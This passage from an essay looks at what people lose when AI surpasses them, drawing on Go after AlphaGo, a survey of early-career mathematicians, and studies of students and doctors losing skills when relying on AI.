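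When Lee Sedol announced his retirement from professional Go in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, he said that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one player. He was 36 and had quarrelled with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But he gave the same explanation in 2024, when he told *The New York Times* that he "could no longer enjoy the game". He said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had disappeared since AI arrived.

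Lee seems to have lost more than a runner loses to a car, even though Go is a game. He had learned it as an art, and he wanted to find moves that nobody had thought of. After AlphaGo, he could still beat other people, but it was much harder for him to add anything to what was known about Go. How much a player loses depends on why they play. A player who wants an enjoyable contest with an equal can still have it, while a player who wants to discover the best moves is in the same position as a mathematician looking for proofs.

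Professional Go players as a group have improved. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's preferred move. If the player's move gave a 48 per cent chance and the program's gave 50, the player had lost two percentage points. The quality of moves changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were more likely to be good than new moves had been before AlphaGo.

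Shin's results and Lee's complaint about originality may both be right, because a move can be new to the records even if the player learned the idea from a program. Using a program to judge the moves also favours players who imitate programs, though programs are now so much stronger than people that imitating them is usually an improvement. In a 2025 study of about 750,000 professional moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early part of the game, and that younger players improved more than older ones. Some of this progress may come from memorising openings, but nobody can memorise a whole game of Go, and a player still has to know how to continue when the opponent does something unexpected.

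### What young mathematicians expect to lose

In autumn 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Of the 266 who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 per cent said it had gone down over the last couple of months.

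Brandenberger and colleagues stress that their survey was informal. It spread through their colleagues and by word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. If they were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true figure would be about 44 per cent, still a large share of a profession's newest members. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of problems on 6 October, two days before the survey closed. Opinions may have become gloomier since.

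The figure does not show why people might leave. Many commenters worried about money. One pointed out that a university could spend $2,000 on AI instead of $40,000 a year on a postdoctoral researcher. Someone who leaves because there are no jobs has lost a livelihood. That loss is serious, but governments and universities could prevent it by paying for more jobs, whereas they could not so easily restore a lost sense of purpose.

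The comments are better evidence about purpose. One person was excited that AI would teach us many new things but disappointed that there were problems they would "never have the chance to be the one to solve". Another, who had written papers about proofs that AI had discovered, thought the results were nice and good for a CV but added, "I am not proud of them". Bradford's account would predict this, since the products were valuable but someone or something else did the difficult part.

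Others had different purposes and lost less. One wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it illogical to give up mathematics because AI was better at it, since mathematics would be just as beautiful. Several were glad that AI spared them from getting stuck on tedious details, the lower steps in Hurka's terms. One of them now had more time for the higher steps, such as choosing problems and seeing how the pieces fit together, but expected AI to overtake them at those too within about a year.

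Some of the loss may come from the way mathematicians give credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says his best work was inventing definitions that made the theorems easy to prove. Yet in his profession "definitions are worth zero points", and the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems. If universities rewarded new concepts and clear explanations as highly as proofs, mathematicians would have more ways to succeed. But one survey respondent found it hard to imagine anyone paying for explanation on a large scale, and thought mathematicians who expected it to become their job were deluding themselves slightly.

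Anyone changing the rewards would also have to find another way to judge ability. A published proof was once good evidence that its author could do mathematics, but Klowden and Tao observe that AI separates intellectual products from the thinking people used to need to create them. One young mathematician asked how a hiring committee would recognise ability if AI could reproduce all of a candidate's papers.

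### Whether people also lose their skills

Someone who relies on a machine may become worse at thinking without it. One graduate student in the survey had begun asking AI to explain difficult arguments instead of working through them, and wrote that this was "making me stupider" because going back to the old way was harder each time.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested a similar effect in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only their notes and textbooks, another could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give them the answers, and the last had a version that gave hints teachers had helped to write. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and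 students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher.

Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, or about 50 marks instead of 60. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI. Because the versions were assigned at random, the chatbot very probably caused the difference. But the experiment lasted only a few sessions, and it shows students failing to learn a skill rather than losing one they already had.

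Some evidence suggests that experts lose skills too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

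Go players improved when they had access to machines far better than themselves, while the Turkish students got worse. One likely reason is that tournament players have to compete without the machine, so they must understand its moves well enough to use them alone. Bastani's tutor withheld the answer, so students had to do something similar. A researcher who can use AI every day has no such test to prepare for, and will have to choose to work without it now and then to keep the skill.

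Preserving a skill that machines perform better would sometimes be worth the trouble. A doctor may need the skill when the machine fails, and people who want to keep control of machines have to understand what the machines are doing. But we do not need to preserve every skill; few people regret that they cannot find square roots by hand.

### Where games are a fair guide to science

Chess and Go are good evidence that people can keep enjoying something that machines do better, and can learn from the machines. The same should be true for people who study mathematics because they like it or want to understand it, and for contests between mathematicians, whose organisers can ban AI just as marathon organisers ban cars.

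Games are a poor guide to what people lose when machines make discoveries. Two people can play a new game tomorrow whatever a computer played today, but a theorem needs only one proof before everyone can know that it is true. Although there will always be more theorems, people can be the first to prove only those that machines have not already proved.

It is also much harder to keep machines out of mathematics than out of chess. A stranger using a chess program at home does not spoil anyone else's tournament, and a referee can disqualify a player who cheats. Brandenberger and colleagues quote a member of a research group that had agreed to work on a problem mostly without AI. A visiting student heard about it, gave the problem to an AI system, and privately sent the group's leader a proof. The student had broken no rule of mathematics, and the proof may well have been useful, but it ended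 the search for everyone in the group, even though the student had never accepted the group's rules.

Mathematicians could agree to set some problems aside for people, and the agreement might hold if they cared enough about it. Medical researchers could not decently do the same. A cancer laboratory that refused to use a better machine would be making patients wait just so its scientists could make the discovery themselves.
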